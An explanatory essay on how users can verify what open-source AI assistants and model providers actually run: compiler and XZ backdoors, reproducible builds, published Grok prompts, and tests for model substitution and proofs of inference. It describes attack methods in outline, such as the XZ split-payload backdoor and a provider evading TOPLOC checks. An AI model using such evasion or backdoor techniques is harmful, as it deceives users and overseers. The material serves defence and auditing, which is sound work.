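Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how far a program can depart from its source. Thompson was one of the creators of the Unix operating system, and the target was a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a program a machine can run. The trick had three steps:

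1. Thompson added code to the compiler that recognised when it was compiling Unix's login program and inserted a second password, which Thompson knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this.
2. Thompson then added code that recognised when the compiler was compiling a new version of itself, and inserted both additions into the result.
3. Thompson compiled this source once, installed the result as the official compiler, and deleted both additions from the source.

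After that, anyone who compiled the compiler's clean source got a doctored compiler, and anyone who used it to compile the login program got one that accepted a secret password. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023) describes running the compiler again for the lecture's fortieth anniversary and shows that the trick still works.

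For about twenty years people widely assumed that this attack had no good answer. Wheeler, in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a paper from 2005, proposed one that uses a second compiler by other developers. Suppose someone suspects compiler A and has its published source:

1. They compile that source with the second compiler, which gives them program B. Its bytes differ from A's, because two compilers translate the same text differently, but it should do the same job.
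2. They compile the same source again, this time with B, which gives them program C.
3. They compare C with A, byte for byte.

If A lacks Thompson's additions and its makers used it to compile itself, A and B turn the same source into the same output, so C matches A exactly. If A contains the additions, C will lack them and the two files will differ. The test misses the additions only if the second compiler contains them too, which is unlikely when unrelated people wrote it. Wheeler developed the method further in a 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*.

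The tools that turn OpenClaw's source into its npm package could add code that isn't in the source, as Thompson's compiler did. Thompson noted that any program that handles other programs could do the same, and that tampering is harder to detect the closer the program is to the hardware.

### XZ Utils

Attackers have used easier methods than a doctored compiler. Many Linux systems use XZ Utils, a set of compression tools. Over about three years, somebody using the name Jia Tan won the maintainer's trust and gained the right to publish releases. In early 2024, Jia Tan released two versions with a backdoor. It let anyone who held a particular key take control of affected machines through SSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote computers.

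*How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) explains how the attacker split the backdoor between two places. The harmful machine code was in the public repository, hidden in files that appeared to be for testing the decompressor. The instructions that extracted and activated it were only in the release archives, the bundles of source code that Jia Tan prepared for each version. Only people who built XZ from the official release could therefore get the backdoor.

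Maintainers routinely add manuals and set-up scripts to release archives to make the program easier to build, so a difference between an archive and the code repository was not suspicious in itself. The activating script also ran only under certain conditions, such as when someone was building a package for Debian or a similar system, which made its effects harder for investigators to reproduce.

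Andres Freund, a software developer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor after noticing that logging in took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3 and tracing the delay to XZ. In a report quoted in full by Delalande (2024), in *Re: backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma*, Freund wrote that the affected versions had so far reached mostly pre-release editions of Linux. The public record of changes then let people reconstruct much of what Jia Tan had done. But a careful reading of the repository would not have revealed the whole attack, because part of it was never there.

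### What a reproducible build can catch

A build is reproducible if everyone who builds the program from the same source gets an identical file. Most software needs some work to meet this standard. A build tool may write the date into the program or list items in a random order, so two builds can have different hashes even if nobody tampered with either, and the mismatch alone doesn't reveal whether someone did. Once developers have removed these variations, any mismatch is a reason to investigate.

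Rebuilding a program from its published code is a better check when the result is compared with the file users receive. According to Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that promotes the technique, volunteers at Debian, a Linux distribution, used to build each package twice on test machines and check that the results matched. They now also try to recreate the packages that Debian distributes. If an intruder used the official build machines to alter a package, the two test builds would still match, but an attempt to recreate the official package would fail.

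Reproducibility alone would not have exposed the XZ backdoor. Malka points out that XZ already built reproducibly, so everyone who started from the doctored archive got the same doctored program. He proposes building the program once from the release archive and once from the repository, then comparing the results. A backdoor present only in the archive would make the two programs differ, while extra manuals there should not.

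Malka develops NixOS, a Linux distribution that shipped the doctored version of XZ. NixOS could not just build XZ from the repository instead, because it needed XZ to unpack the tools for that build. Malka therefore suggests doing the second build later, once those tools exist. Debian is attempting a more general check. According to Reproducible Builds, the developer Lucas Nussbaum announced Debaudit in March 2026, a service that tests whether Debian's copy of a program's source faithfully represents the original.

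Each of these checks reveals some kinds of tampering and misses others:

| Where the tampering is | Does a rebuild from the release archive reveal it? | Does a build from the repository reveal it? | Does Wheeler's test of the compiler reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The official build machine | Yes | Yes | No |
| The release archive only, as with XZ | No | Yes | No |
| The compiler, as with Thompson | Only if the rebuilder has a clean compiler | Only if the rebuilder has a clean compiler | Yes |
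| The public repository | No | No | No |

Only people who read or test the code can detect tampering in the repository itself. The other checks just ensure that those people are examining the program that runs.

### How much software builds reproducibly

Debian has gone furthest in making reproducibility a rule. In *bits from the release team* (2026), its release managers announced that from 9 May 2026 their software would block new packages that can't be reproduced, and existing packages that stop being reproducible, from entering the next version of Debian. Gevers (2026), in *Re: bits from the release team*, added that there would be exceptions, which the team hopes to reduce over time. Rudra (2026), in *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory*, reports that 98.29% of the packages that are the same on every type of processor are reproducible.

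The share is lower in IzzyOnDroid, an independent collection of Android apps, where Reproducible Builds reported in June 2026 that two-thirds of the apps built reproducibly. An app store can also undo developers' work to make their builds reproducible. Reproducible Builds (2025) reported that Google's Play Store had broken reproducible builds for the messaging app Signal.

The code that runs can also differ from the published source in languages that need no separate compilation step, such as Python. Python saves a translated copy of each program in a cache file so that the program starts faster. Marc Ohm, Timo Pohl, Ben Swierzy and Michael Meier showed that an attacker can put harmful code in the cache file and leave the readable source untouched. They found about 12,500 packages in Python's public library that came with cache files. None of the files they examined contained such malware,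 but someone who read only the source in those packages would not have read everything that could run.

### What OpenClaw's releases prove

OpenClaw's *Release policy* includes several useful protections but does not commit to reproducible builds. The developers sign the label that marks each release in the repository, so an impostor cannot easily move it to other code. They never replace a published version, and any fix gets a new version number. For selected official plugins, the policy also requires them to publish exactly the files they tested. None of these measures lets an outsider recreate a package from the repository and confirm that it matches the published one. It is unclear whether any other open assistant does better.

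OpenClaw's release process also checks provenance, a signed record of where a package came from. GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) explains that this record links a package to its source repository and the instructions used to build it. According to npm's *Viewing package provenance*, a green check mark beside the version number means the package has such a record. Clicking the check mark shows where and how the package was built.

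Provenance would make an attack like the one on XZ harder. If a maintainer doctored a package on a private laptop and uploaded it, the package would lack a valid record from the build service. But users have to trust that service. GitHub stores OpenClaw's code, runs the machines that create these records, and owns npm. A reproducible build would let people who don't trust GitHub repeat the build on their own machines.

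Kettle, a system that André Arko and Amean Asad described in May 2026, builds software inside protected hardware, which signs a record of the source code, the tools and the finished file. Users then rely on the chip's manufacturer instead of whoever operates the build machine.

OpenClaw depends on hundreds of packages from other developers, each with its own versions, which raises a similar problem. OpenClaw's *npm shrinkwrap*, from July 2026, describes a list inside each package that sets the exact versions npm installs. Without such a list, two people who install the same version of OpenClaw on different days may get different code. By November, OpenClaw was also publishing these lists separately for people who repackage the program.

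OpenClaw could install plugins from ClawHub without checking that the files were intact, according to OSV's *GHSA-3vvq-q2qc-7rmp*, an entry in a public database of security flaws. A user could have read a plugin's code, approved it, and received an altered copy. The developers fixed this in April 2026.

Cautious users can avoid some of these problems today in two ways, though both take more skill than clicking on a check mark. OpenClaw lets them build and run the latest code from the repository on their own machine, although that code has not passed the checks required for a stable release. They can also examine the installed package, since compressed JavaScript is still text that an expert or an AI model can work through.

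If OpenClaw published build instructions that produced an identical package every time, two or three unrelated groups could rebuild each release from the repository and publish the hashes they got. OpenClaw's updater could then refuse any release those groups had not confirmed. Ordinary users would benefit without building anything themselves, as they do with Debian.

### Yesterday's inspection and today's version

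Even a match between source and package holds for only one version. OpenClaw numbers its releases within each month, and its September 2026 releases reached at least 2026.9.7, an average of about one every four days. Someone who spent two weeks reading the code would finish about three releases behind.

OpenClaw leaves automatic updates off by default. If a user turns them on for stable releases, each update installs after a delay of 6 to 18 hours, varied to spread installations out. The delay gives other people time to notice a bad release. It would have been long enough in the Paperclip case, where defenders caught the malicious Python packages within two hours, but not in the XZ case, where the first doctored version was public for about five weeks before Freund's report.

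According to OpenClaw's *Updating*, the assistant can also update itself when a user asks it to in a chat message, or when a scheduled task set up by the person who runs it starts an update. OpenClaw checks that whoever asks has permission. The guide warns that "matching versions do not prove that two artifacts contain the same code", which is why the program reinstalls a package file that a user has chosen by hand even when its version number matches the installed one.

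Refusing updates is a poor solution, because old versions keep faults that attackers already know about. Requiring every update to appear in a transparency log would help more, because a maker could not then secretly send a harmful version to one user. OpenClaw's rule against replacing published versions is a step towards this, but users must trust OpenClaw and npm to follow it.

### GAIA's hosted service and "the same transparency"

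Self-hosting users at least have the program on their own disk, while users of a hosted service do not. Some makers treat the two as equivalent. GAIA is an open-source assistant that works with its users' e-mail, files and schedules. Randeriya (2025), writing on behalf of its makers in *Why Open Source?*, says people will not trust such a program "unless they can see how it actually works." Randeriya adds that GAIA's hosted version offers "the same transparency with none of the technical burden", since users can inspect or modify the code whenever they want.

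Anyone can read GAIA's code, but users can learn more about the program that handles their mail if they host it themselves. Suppose a user wants to know whether GAIA keeps a copy of Priya's e-mail after answering it. If they host GAIA themselves, they can read the code that stores messages and then look in the database on their own machine. A user of the hosted version can read the same code but cannot look in the company's database or check which version of the program its server is running.

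Even an honest company may run a service that differs from what its published code shows. Its server may run code that is a few weeks older than the repository or a few changes newer. An engineer may have turned on detailed logging to find a fault and forgotten to turn it off. Backups may keep messages that the program has deleted, and the repository does not show which employees have the database password. As Stallman argued, the right to modify the code does not extend to the copy on the company's server.

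Users can run some tests from outside. They could add an invented contact to the assistant's address book, with an e-mail address they have given to nobody else, and see whether advertisers write to it. A message would be strong evidence of a leak, but getting none would prove very little, because a company can store data for years without using it in a way that anyone notices.

Randeriya says most people lack the hardware and technical knowledge to run large models themselves, and offers the hosted version for them. This is a sensible reason to offer it, but it means the people least able to check the program themselves use the version that nobody outside the company can check. They can still move to a copy of their own, which users of a closed assistant cannot do.

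### Which parts of Lumo are open

Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss company Proton, shows why it matters which program a maker has published. *Proton Lumo*, an entry in the open-source software directory OpenAlternative, says Proton stores chats in a form the company cannot read, keeps no logs and does not train models on conversations. It adds that Lumo's open-source code lets anyone verify that Proton does not collect people's messages for such purposes.

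The repository in that entry contains Proton's web clients, which run in the user's browser and are published under the GNU General Public License (GPL). The published code can support Proton's first promise. If the browser encrypts a chat with a key only the user holds before sending it to storage, a programmer can find the code that does this and confirm that Proton receives only scrambled text.

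Proton's promise to keep no logs applies to its servers. The server that runs the model needs each question in readable form, and the browser's code cannot show whether the server saves a copy. The directory's claim is therefore right about stored chats but wrong about logs. For logs, users have to rely on Proton's word and the laws that bind it.

The code a browser runs may also differ from the code people can read. A browser normally downloads a web program afresh from the maker's server, so users can receive a new version without choosing to install it. Proton could in principle send one user a version without the encryption while everyone else receives the published one. An installed app is easier to check, because a copy stays on the user's device and researchers can compare it with other people's.

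### A duty to publish is not proof

Under the GPL, an open-source licence, a company that gives people copies of a program must also offer them the source. A company that only runs the program on its own server gives nobody a copy, so it can change the program and keep the changes secret. But under the GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL), which the Free Software Foundation published in 2007, anyone who modifies a program and lets people use it over a network must offer those users the source of the modified version.

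Suppose a company takes an AGPL assistant, adds a function that copies every user's contacts, and opens a paid service. The licence requires the company to offer its users the source, including that function. If it leaves the function out, it breaks the licence, but its users see a repository that works and looks complete, so they cannot tell that anything is missing. The copyright holder can sue only if someone discovers the omission.

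The AGPL does not bind a company that owns all the rights in its own assistant, because a licence sets conditions for people who use someone else's copyrighted work. The company can publish the program under the AGPL and run a different version on its own server. This changes if outside volunteers have contributed code and kept their rights in it, because the company then needs their permission to use it.

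The AGPL is still worth having because it gives competitors and users a legal claim to improvements they would otherwise never see, and it makes secret changes a breach that a court can punish. But users who want to know what a server is running now need evidence from the server itself. GAIA or Lumo could provide it by combining remote attestation with a reproducible build.

### Grok's published prompts

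A system prompt is much shorter than a program, and anyone who can read English can judge it. xAI began publishing the prompts for its chatbot Grok after a failure on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. According to xAI, somebody had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3.15 that morning (quoted in Neowin, 2025).

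According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the person who made the change had bypassed xAI's review process. xAI promised to stop employees changing the prompt without review, to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and to publish its prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change. It had blamed an unauthorised change for another incident that February.

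Readers of the repository learned something about what xAI wanted from its model. Techyes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reports that one instruction told Grok to be "extremely skeptical", and adds that Anthropic also publishes its system prompts. GitHub's history also showed when xAI added or removed a line in the published version. If a company publishes a biased instruction, people can understand it without special skill, and journalists can quote it to the company.

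Readers could not confirm that Grok was receiving the published prompt. The person who evaded review in May could have changed the prompt on the server without touching the repository, unless xAI had set up the server to load its prompt only from the repository. Readers also could not tell whether other software added instructions before the prompt reached Grok, as Codex can do with OpenClaw's prompts.

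People sometimes get a chatbot to recite its instructions, which provides a rough check on the published prompt. If many users extract the same text on the same day and it matches the repository, the published prompt is probably genuine. But a model can invent instructions, leave some out or follow an order to keep them secret, so a mismatch is hard to interpret.

In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks in public posts. People who looked at the repository found that xAI had recently told the model not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, as long as it could support them. They then saw xAI remove the line, and The Decoder (2025) reported that the company had reversed its changes to the prompt. At this stage, publishing the prompt seemed to be working as xAI had promised, since outsiders had found a plausible cause themselves.

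A few days later xAI gave a different explanation. It blamed a change, active for about sixteen hours, to code "upstream" of the bot. It said old instructions had come back into use and led Grok to echo the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones. Outsiders could not check this account because the public repository contained the prompts but not the code that assembled and delivered them. They also could not rule out that the line they had found was partly to blame.

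Khoj's makers had blamed this kind of uncertainty on closed software. xAI had open-sourced part of its system, which gave outsiders better grounds for suspicion but no way to check whether it was justified.

With WhatsApp's private AI features, a user's phone can confirm that the server is using a prompt whose hash has been logged, but the public cannot read the prompt. If a company published its prompts and also let users confirm that its servers used them, people could read the instructions behind an answer and know they were the real ones. The logged hash would have to cover everything added to the user's words before they reached the model.

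## Can a user tell which model is answering?

Even with proof that a server used a published prompt, a user would not know which model had received it. OpenClaw's code shows which model the program requests, and the server's reply normally includes a model name. But the provider controls the server and can attach any name to any text. Someone who chose Claude to answer Priya's e-mail cannot learn from the assistant's code whether Claude wrote the answer.

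In model substitution, a service runs a different or degraded model under the name of the one the customer chose. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains why a provider might do this. The provider could replace a large model with a smaller one to save money, or send requests to a less busy model when demand is high. It could also quantise the model, storing its weights less precisely so that they take up less memory. This makes the model cheaper to run, and it often answers almost as well.

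Degradation can also be accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's own service that went unnoticed for weeks. The bug stopped the model from choosing its most likely next words, and some questions in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. The paper also cites tests of companies that ran the open-weight model Kimi K2. At some of them, the model's tool use was only 61–72% similar to a reference copy's. Assistants depend on tools, so a fault like this would affect them directly.

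### What an honest service has to satisfy

In their November 2026 survey, Zhou and colleagues give a formal definition of an honest service. For every request x in an agreed set, two conditions must hold:

1. D(S(x), M(x)) ≤ ε
2. c(x) = π(t(x))

In the first condition, M(x) is every reply the promised model could give to x, with its probability, and S(x) is the same for whatever the server runs. D measures the distance between the two, and ε is a small allowance for harmless differences in chips and software. In the second condition, t(x) is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the service used, π(t(x)) is the published price for that many tokens, and c(x) is the amount charged.

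The definition compares probabilities because a model normally picks each token partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. A single reply is therefore weak evidence of which model wrote it. For example, almost any model could have told Priya that three o'clock on Thursday is fine.

The first condition also covers hidden reasoning, the text that some models write before they answer and that customers never see. Customers pay for the tokens in this text, which often outnumber those in the answer by more than ten to one. A provider could pad the reasoning or charge for tokens the model never generated. None of the methods in the survey lets customers check the bill on their own.

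### Checks that use only the replies

The simplest check is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues asked four open-weight models such questions 500 times each. The models could usually name their family and maker, but fewer than 5% of their answers about size or quantisation were right. The researchers then told three of the models, in a system prompt, that they were Meta's Llama, and those three identified themselves correctly much less often.

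Exam scores are not much better. On one widely used test, Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% and a quantised copy scored 77.84%, a gap a customer could easily put down to chance. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known exam questions and send only those to the genuine model. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style can tell different models apart about 98% of the time, but Cai and colleagues found that these programs did no better than guessing at telling quantised models from the originals.

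Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed a more systematic method called model equality testing. The tester runs the model's published weights on a trusted machine and compares samples of the output with samples from the service. The comparison uses a two-sample test, a standard statistical check of whether two sets of data could have come from the same source.

Suppose the tester asks the reference model and the service to name a fruit, and counts two answers as similar only if they are the same word. The reference model answers "apple" 80% of the time and "pear" 20% of the time, while the service gives each answer half the time. Two answers from the reference model match with probability 0.68, two from the service with probability 0.5, and one from each also with probability 0.5. The test adds the first two figures and subtracts twice the third, which gives 0.18. If both sources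 gave each answer with the same probability, the result would be zero.

Two samples of answers would differ a little even if the models were identical. The tester therefore mixes all the answers together, splits them into two groups at random, and recalculates the figure, repeating this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a figure as large as the original, the tester concludes that the models differ.

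With about ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% across the kinds of distortion its developers tried. In a typical case, it would therefore miss about one altered model in four. In mid-2024 the developers used it on nine companies that served Llama models. Answers from 11 of the 31 endpoints (a company's service for one model) differed from those produced by Meta's weights. This does not show that anyone cheated, because a provider may quantise a model openly or use different software.

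Cai and colleagues found cases where the test does much worse. It rarely detected that a provider had quantised one of the smaller models. With larger models, it did no better than chance when the provider substituted another model for only one request in five. They also point out that different software can make two honest services differ enough to fail the test.

### Telling models apart by their habits

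Model equality testing needs a reference copy of the model a service claims to run. Fingerprinting instead compares the service's answers to chosen questions with a library of answers from many models, so it can also suggest which model is answering. The best-known tool, LLMmap, can distinguish 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy after eight exchanges, according to Zhou and colleagues.

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, July 2026) showed that one-word answers can be enough to identify a language model. Language models are bad at choosing at random, and their biases differ. When Bruckner asked models for a random number between 1 and 100, Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, Llama 3.3 favoured 53, and Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. GPT-4o spread its answers over several numbers, including 42, 37 and 57.

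Bruckner gave 165 models ten such tasks, including choosing a colour, an animal or a city, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Collecting about 326,000 answers cost $34.44. To check a service, a tester repeats some of the questions and measures how far the service's answers differ from those of a trusted copy of the model. The service fails if the difference exceeds a threshold the tester sets.

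A stricter threshold fails more honest services but passes fewer impostors. When Bruckner set the threshold so that both error rates were equal, each was 7.3% with all the questions and 10.6% with eight of them. The eight-question test takes about 120 one-word answers and costs at most a few cents.

A test with a 7.3% error rate can still mislead someone who tests many services. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 services are dishonest. About 46 of them would fail the test, but so would about 69 of the 950 honest ones. Most of the services that failed would be honest, so a failed test is a reason to look closer but doesn't prove that a service is dishonest.

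The method also leaves out some models that people might use in an assistant. Bruckner excluded endpoints that force the model to do hidden reasoning before it answers, because the fingerprint depends on the model's immediate response. The error rates measure how well the test distinguishes one model from another, not how often it would detect that a provider had quantised the right model.

### How many requests a customer has to test

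A provider can send only a random share q of requests to a different model. If a customer sends n test questions, or probes, the chance that at least one reaches the wrong model is 1 − (1 − q)^n, because each probe reaches the right model with probability 1 − q, and all n do so with probability (1 − q)^n.

| Share of requests substituted | Chance that 50 probes include a substituted one | Probes needed for a 95% chance |
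|---|---|---|
| 20% | Over 99.99% | 14 |
| 5% | 92% | 59 |
| 1% | 40% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2,995 |

These figures are the best case for a customer, who may reach the wrong model without recognising it. In the first row, 50 probes are almost certain to reach the substitute, yet model equality testing did no better than chance at this rate of substitution in experiments by Cai and colleagues, because a few unusual answers are hard to detect among many normal ones.

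Judging each reply separately would not solve this. If a method wrongly flagged only 5% of genuine replies, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 probes of an honest service would also be 92%. The tester would see an alarm almost as often at an honest service as at a dishonest one.

The formula also assumes that the provider substitutes models at random. A provider that used a cheaper model only at busy times would pass any test done at quiet times. If it used the cheaper model only for long requests, it would pass Bruckner's test, because the test's questions are short. Bruckner recommends rewording the questions and mixing them with ordinary traffic so that the provider cannot easily spot them, but has not yet tested whether rewording changes a model's answers.

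An open-source assistant could make such tests easier. Its developers could have each user's copy send an occasional probe, and users could pool the answers. If a provider substituted another model for 1% of requests and 1,000 users each sent one probe, at least one probe would almost certainly reach the substitute. Pooling would also supply the large samples that the statistical tests need, but it would not help a user whom the provider had singled out.

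### An audit of resold access

Some users reach a model through a reseller, because the maker does not serve their country or because the reseller is cheaper. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested such services between September and December 2025. The researchers, most of them at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, searched code published with academic papers for the addresses of unofficial services. They found 17 resellers, which had supplied models for 187 papers.

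Researchers tested eight models at each of three popular resellers, for a total of 24 endpoints. Eleven failed the LLMmap fingerprint test because their answers matched a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the right model, but unusually loosely. When the researchers ran the test on services they had set up themselves, it wrongly failed 3% of the honest cases. At that rate, fewer than one of the 24 endpoints should have failed by mistake.

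In the most striking result, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. One question concerned a patient in labour with heavy bleeding who asks to move to another hospital. Google's service gave the correct answer in all three attempts, to treat the patient and arrange the transfer after a written request, while all three resellers gave the same wrong answer every time.

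Yet Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three resellers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers supplied the genuine model but switched off or sharply reduced its reasoning to save money. If so, the resellers named the model accurately, but customers still did not get what they had paid for. A fingerprint can indicate which model is answering but not how well the service is running it.

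A fingerprint match also doesn't prove that a particular model wrote the answers. At two of the resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 matched the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. But its scores on a difficult mathematics exam were only 2 to 8 percentage points below those of the official GPT-5, a much smaller gap than one would expect from such a small model. Those endpoints differed from the official one in some way, but they may not have been running GLM-4-9B.

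In four of the eleven failures, the answers matched a larger or newer model from the same family as the advertised one. For example, two endpoints sold as Gemini 2.0 Flash looked like Gemini 2.5 Flash. The resellers may have supplied a different model for their own convenience, or the test may have confused closely related models. The eleven failures therefore may not all be cases of a reseller delivering an inferior model.

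The researchers found no link between a reseller's price and the loss of accuracy, although 24 endpoints are too few to rule out a modest one. They also report that 15 of the 17 resellers were individuals who did not properly identify themselves, and that four services had closed by the time of writing. A customer who discovered a substitution might have nobody to complain to.

The audit provides little evidence about the most common way of using OpenClaw. A user who gives OpenClaw a key bought directly from Anthropic has no reseller in between. The audit also excluded official cloud partners, services such as OpenRouter that disclose where they send requests, and gateways that use the customer's own key from the model's maker. It covers only three resellers over a few months, and the researchers do not extend its findings about substitution to the other 14.

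### A closed model can only be compared with its own past

Someone who buys Claude from a reseller can compare it with Claude from Anthropic. But nobody outside Anthropic has a reference copy to compare Anthropic's own service with, so customers can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones.

A user could choose a dated version of the model, if the maker offers one, and save its answers to a fixed set of questions on the first day. Repeating the questions each week might reveal a change. If the maker had announced no update, the user would have good reason to ask for an explanation. But the user could not tell from this comparison whether the first answers came from the promised model.

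A user would also find it hard to tell what had changed. A provider can move a model to different chips, update its software or alter a setting without changing the weights. Bruckner found that the same model often gave measurably different answers through different companies. GPT-4 accessed through Microsoft's Azure differed from GPT-4 accessed through OpenAI almost as much as two unrelated models typically do, although there may well be an innocent explanation.

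### Checks that repeat the computation

Providers can make checking much easier by returning extra data with the text, such as log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token. Cai and colleagues regard these as the strongest evidence that software alone can provide, because even quantising a model changes them. But the customer needs the model's weights for comparison, and not every provider returns log probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI returned them for up to 20 possible tokens at each step, while Anthropic returned none.

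The most direct check is to run the same request through a trusted copy of the model and compare the replies. They often differ, even if everyone is honest. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on the chip and on how busy the server is. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model, set to choose its most likely token every time, produced 80 different replies to the same input in 1,000 attempts.

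Their method, DiFR, allows for this:

1. The provider and the checker agree on a seed, a number that determines every random choice the model makes.
2. The provider generates the reply as usual.
3. The checker gives the request and the finished reply to a trusted copy of the model, which works out the token it would have chosen at each position using the same seed.
4. Where the two choices differ, the checker measures how close the decision was.

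At an honest service, over 98% of the tokens match, and most of the remaining choices are very close. A heavily quantised model makes more choices that rounding cannot explain. DiFR could identify such a model almost perfectly from 300 tokens, which is a few paragraphs of text. It was less reliable at detecting very small changes when honest services used different chips.

An earlier method called TOPLOC checks the model's internal calculations instead of its choice of tokens. The provider sends a compact record of some of the numbers inside the model, and the checker repeats the calculation and compares the results. Karvonen and colleagues describe how a provider could evade this check by writing the reply with a cheap model and then running the finished text through the real model to obtain a genuine record. The real model would still have to read everything, which reduces the saving, but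 reading a text takes much less computing time than generating it.

Researchers disagree about what else TOPLOC can detect. Zhou and colleagues say it detects changes in numerical precision, which would include quantisation. Karvonen and colleagues found that it missed small changes of this kind because it applies the same threshold to every model. Their version, which also compares internal numbers, needed only two tokens to detect heavy quantisation and required 25–75% less data from the provider.

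Customers can already use DiFR without the provider's help if the model has open weights. They set the service to always choose the most likely token, so they don't need to agree on a seed, and then replay a few of its answers on a machine they trust. The machine must be able to run the model, but they could rent one for an hour. This does not work for Claude or ChatGPT, because replaying the calculation requires the weights, which customers don't have.

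### Proofs that the right weights produced the reply

Cryptographic proofs could let a customer check that a reply came from a particular model without having its weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties the provider to one set of weights. For each reply, it can then produce a proof that those weights turn the customer's request into that text. Neither the commitment nor a zero-knowledge proof reveals the weights, so a company could use this method for a closed model.

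Such proofs take far more computing than the reply itself. Several systems have reported costs, but for different tasks:

| System | What it proved | Reported cost | Important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | One pass through a model with 13 billion weights | 803 seconds | Slow |
| Sable (November 2026) | 4,096 tokens through a model with 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, or about 6.4 cents | Does not hide the weights |
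| FlashProve (2026) | Batches of 1,024-token texts through a model with 400 billion weights, about 16 billion of them active for each token | About 111 tokens a second on one graphics processor | By default, checks one token per proof |
| FlashProve-Next (November 2026) | Random samples of the work behind one reply from a model with 0.6 billion weights | 450.2 seconds on one graphics processor | By default, may accept a reply if just under half the work is wrong |

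The estimate cited by Karvonen and colleagues, that zkLLM would take 18 days to prove a reply of 2,000 tokens, appears to be far too high. It comes from the same measurement of about 803 seconds that Zhou and colleagues report as under 15 minutes per proof. The estimate multiplies that time by 2,000, as if every token needed a separate proof, but one pass through a model can process a whole finished text. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, also calculates that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM for each weight and token, which is right only if a single zkLLM proof covered about 2,000 tokens.

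Researchers also compare proof times with different baselines. Solberg reports that a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same tokens through Sable's own version of the model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, takes 71 to 93 times as long as a fast commercial-style set-up takes to read a text. The second baseline is much faster, so these ratios do not show that FlashProve is less efficient than Sable.

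FlashProve-Next, which Song developed independently of Anthropic, appears to be the slowest relative to the size of the model, but it does a harder job than Sable. It aims to hide the weights and the system prompt, and it checks the software that providers already use, whereas Sable and FlashProve require a special version of the model that calculates only in whole numbers. For one of the models Solberg tested, the whole-number version's first choice of token matched the original's only 86.3% of the time.

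Song reduces the work of proving by checking random samples of the calculation. If a share σ of the calculation is wrong, k samples find a fault with probability 1 − (1 − σ)^k, the same formula that applies to a customer who sends random probes. The default settings give this guarantee only when at least half the calculation is wrong. Song argues that this is enough for common forms of cheating, because using a cheaper model makes the whole calculation wrong. Lowering the threshold to 10% would make the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation.

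Even at 6.4 cents each, proving every reply would be expensive for an assistant that calls its model hundreds of times a day, so customers could instead pick 50 past replies at random and ask the provider to prove those. At Sable's price, this would cost about $3.20 for replies of the size Solberg tested. If the provider had used a different model for 5% of its replies, there would be a 92% chance that the sample included at least one it could not prove, and customers would recognise a missing proof much more easily than an unusual reply.

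### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof ties a reply to the weights the provider committed to, but it doesn't show that those weights are as good as the provider claims. Gong, Liu and Li pointed out in *Hollow-LLM Attack* (July 2026) that a provider could advertise a very large model and fill most of it with weights that contribute nothing. The provider could then answer customers with the small working part and still produce valid proofs for the large model, so customers could not conclude from a proof that a large model had done the work.

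The objection does not apply to models with public weights, because anyone can inspect them for empty parts. For closed models, it means that a commitment is more useful for identifying a model than for describing it. If independent testers measured the quality of the model behind a particular commitment, customers could use later proofs to confirm that they were still getting that model, and its size would matter less to them than its test results.

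Zhou and colleagues found that customers cannot use any cryptographic or hardware protection unless their provider takes part. The only check on the model's identity in their survey that customers could run without help was model equality testing, which requires the model's weights. They also reviewed seven groups of standards and laws, including the EU's AI Act, and found none that requires providers to let customers verify which model processed a request or how many tokens it used.

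## What can a user know about data sent to the model's provider?

If an assistant is open source, its users can establish exactly what data leaves their machine when the assistant sends a request to the model's provider. After that, they have to take the provider's word for how long it stores the data, which staff read it, whether it trains models on it and who else receives it. Even if Anthropic could prove that Claude had answered Priya's e-mail, the user would not know what Anthropic did with the e-mail afterwards.

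### Reading the code and recording the traffic

According to OpenClaw's *Context*, a request contains the system prompt, the conversation so far, the results of any tools the assistant has used, and attachments. A programmer can find the code that assembles them. langcraft-flux's *Workspace Structure*, a guide to the source, identifies the file that arranges the user's notes within the prompt, which puts the description of the user before the long-term memory. Users who cannot read code can type "/context detail" to see how much space each part takes up, but they must trust the program to report this accurately.

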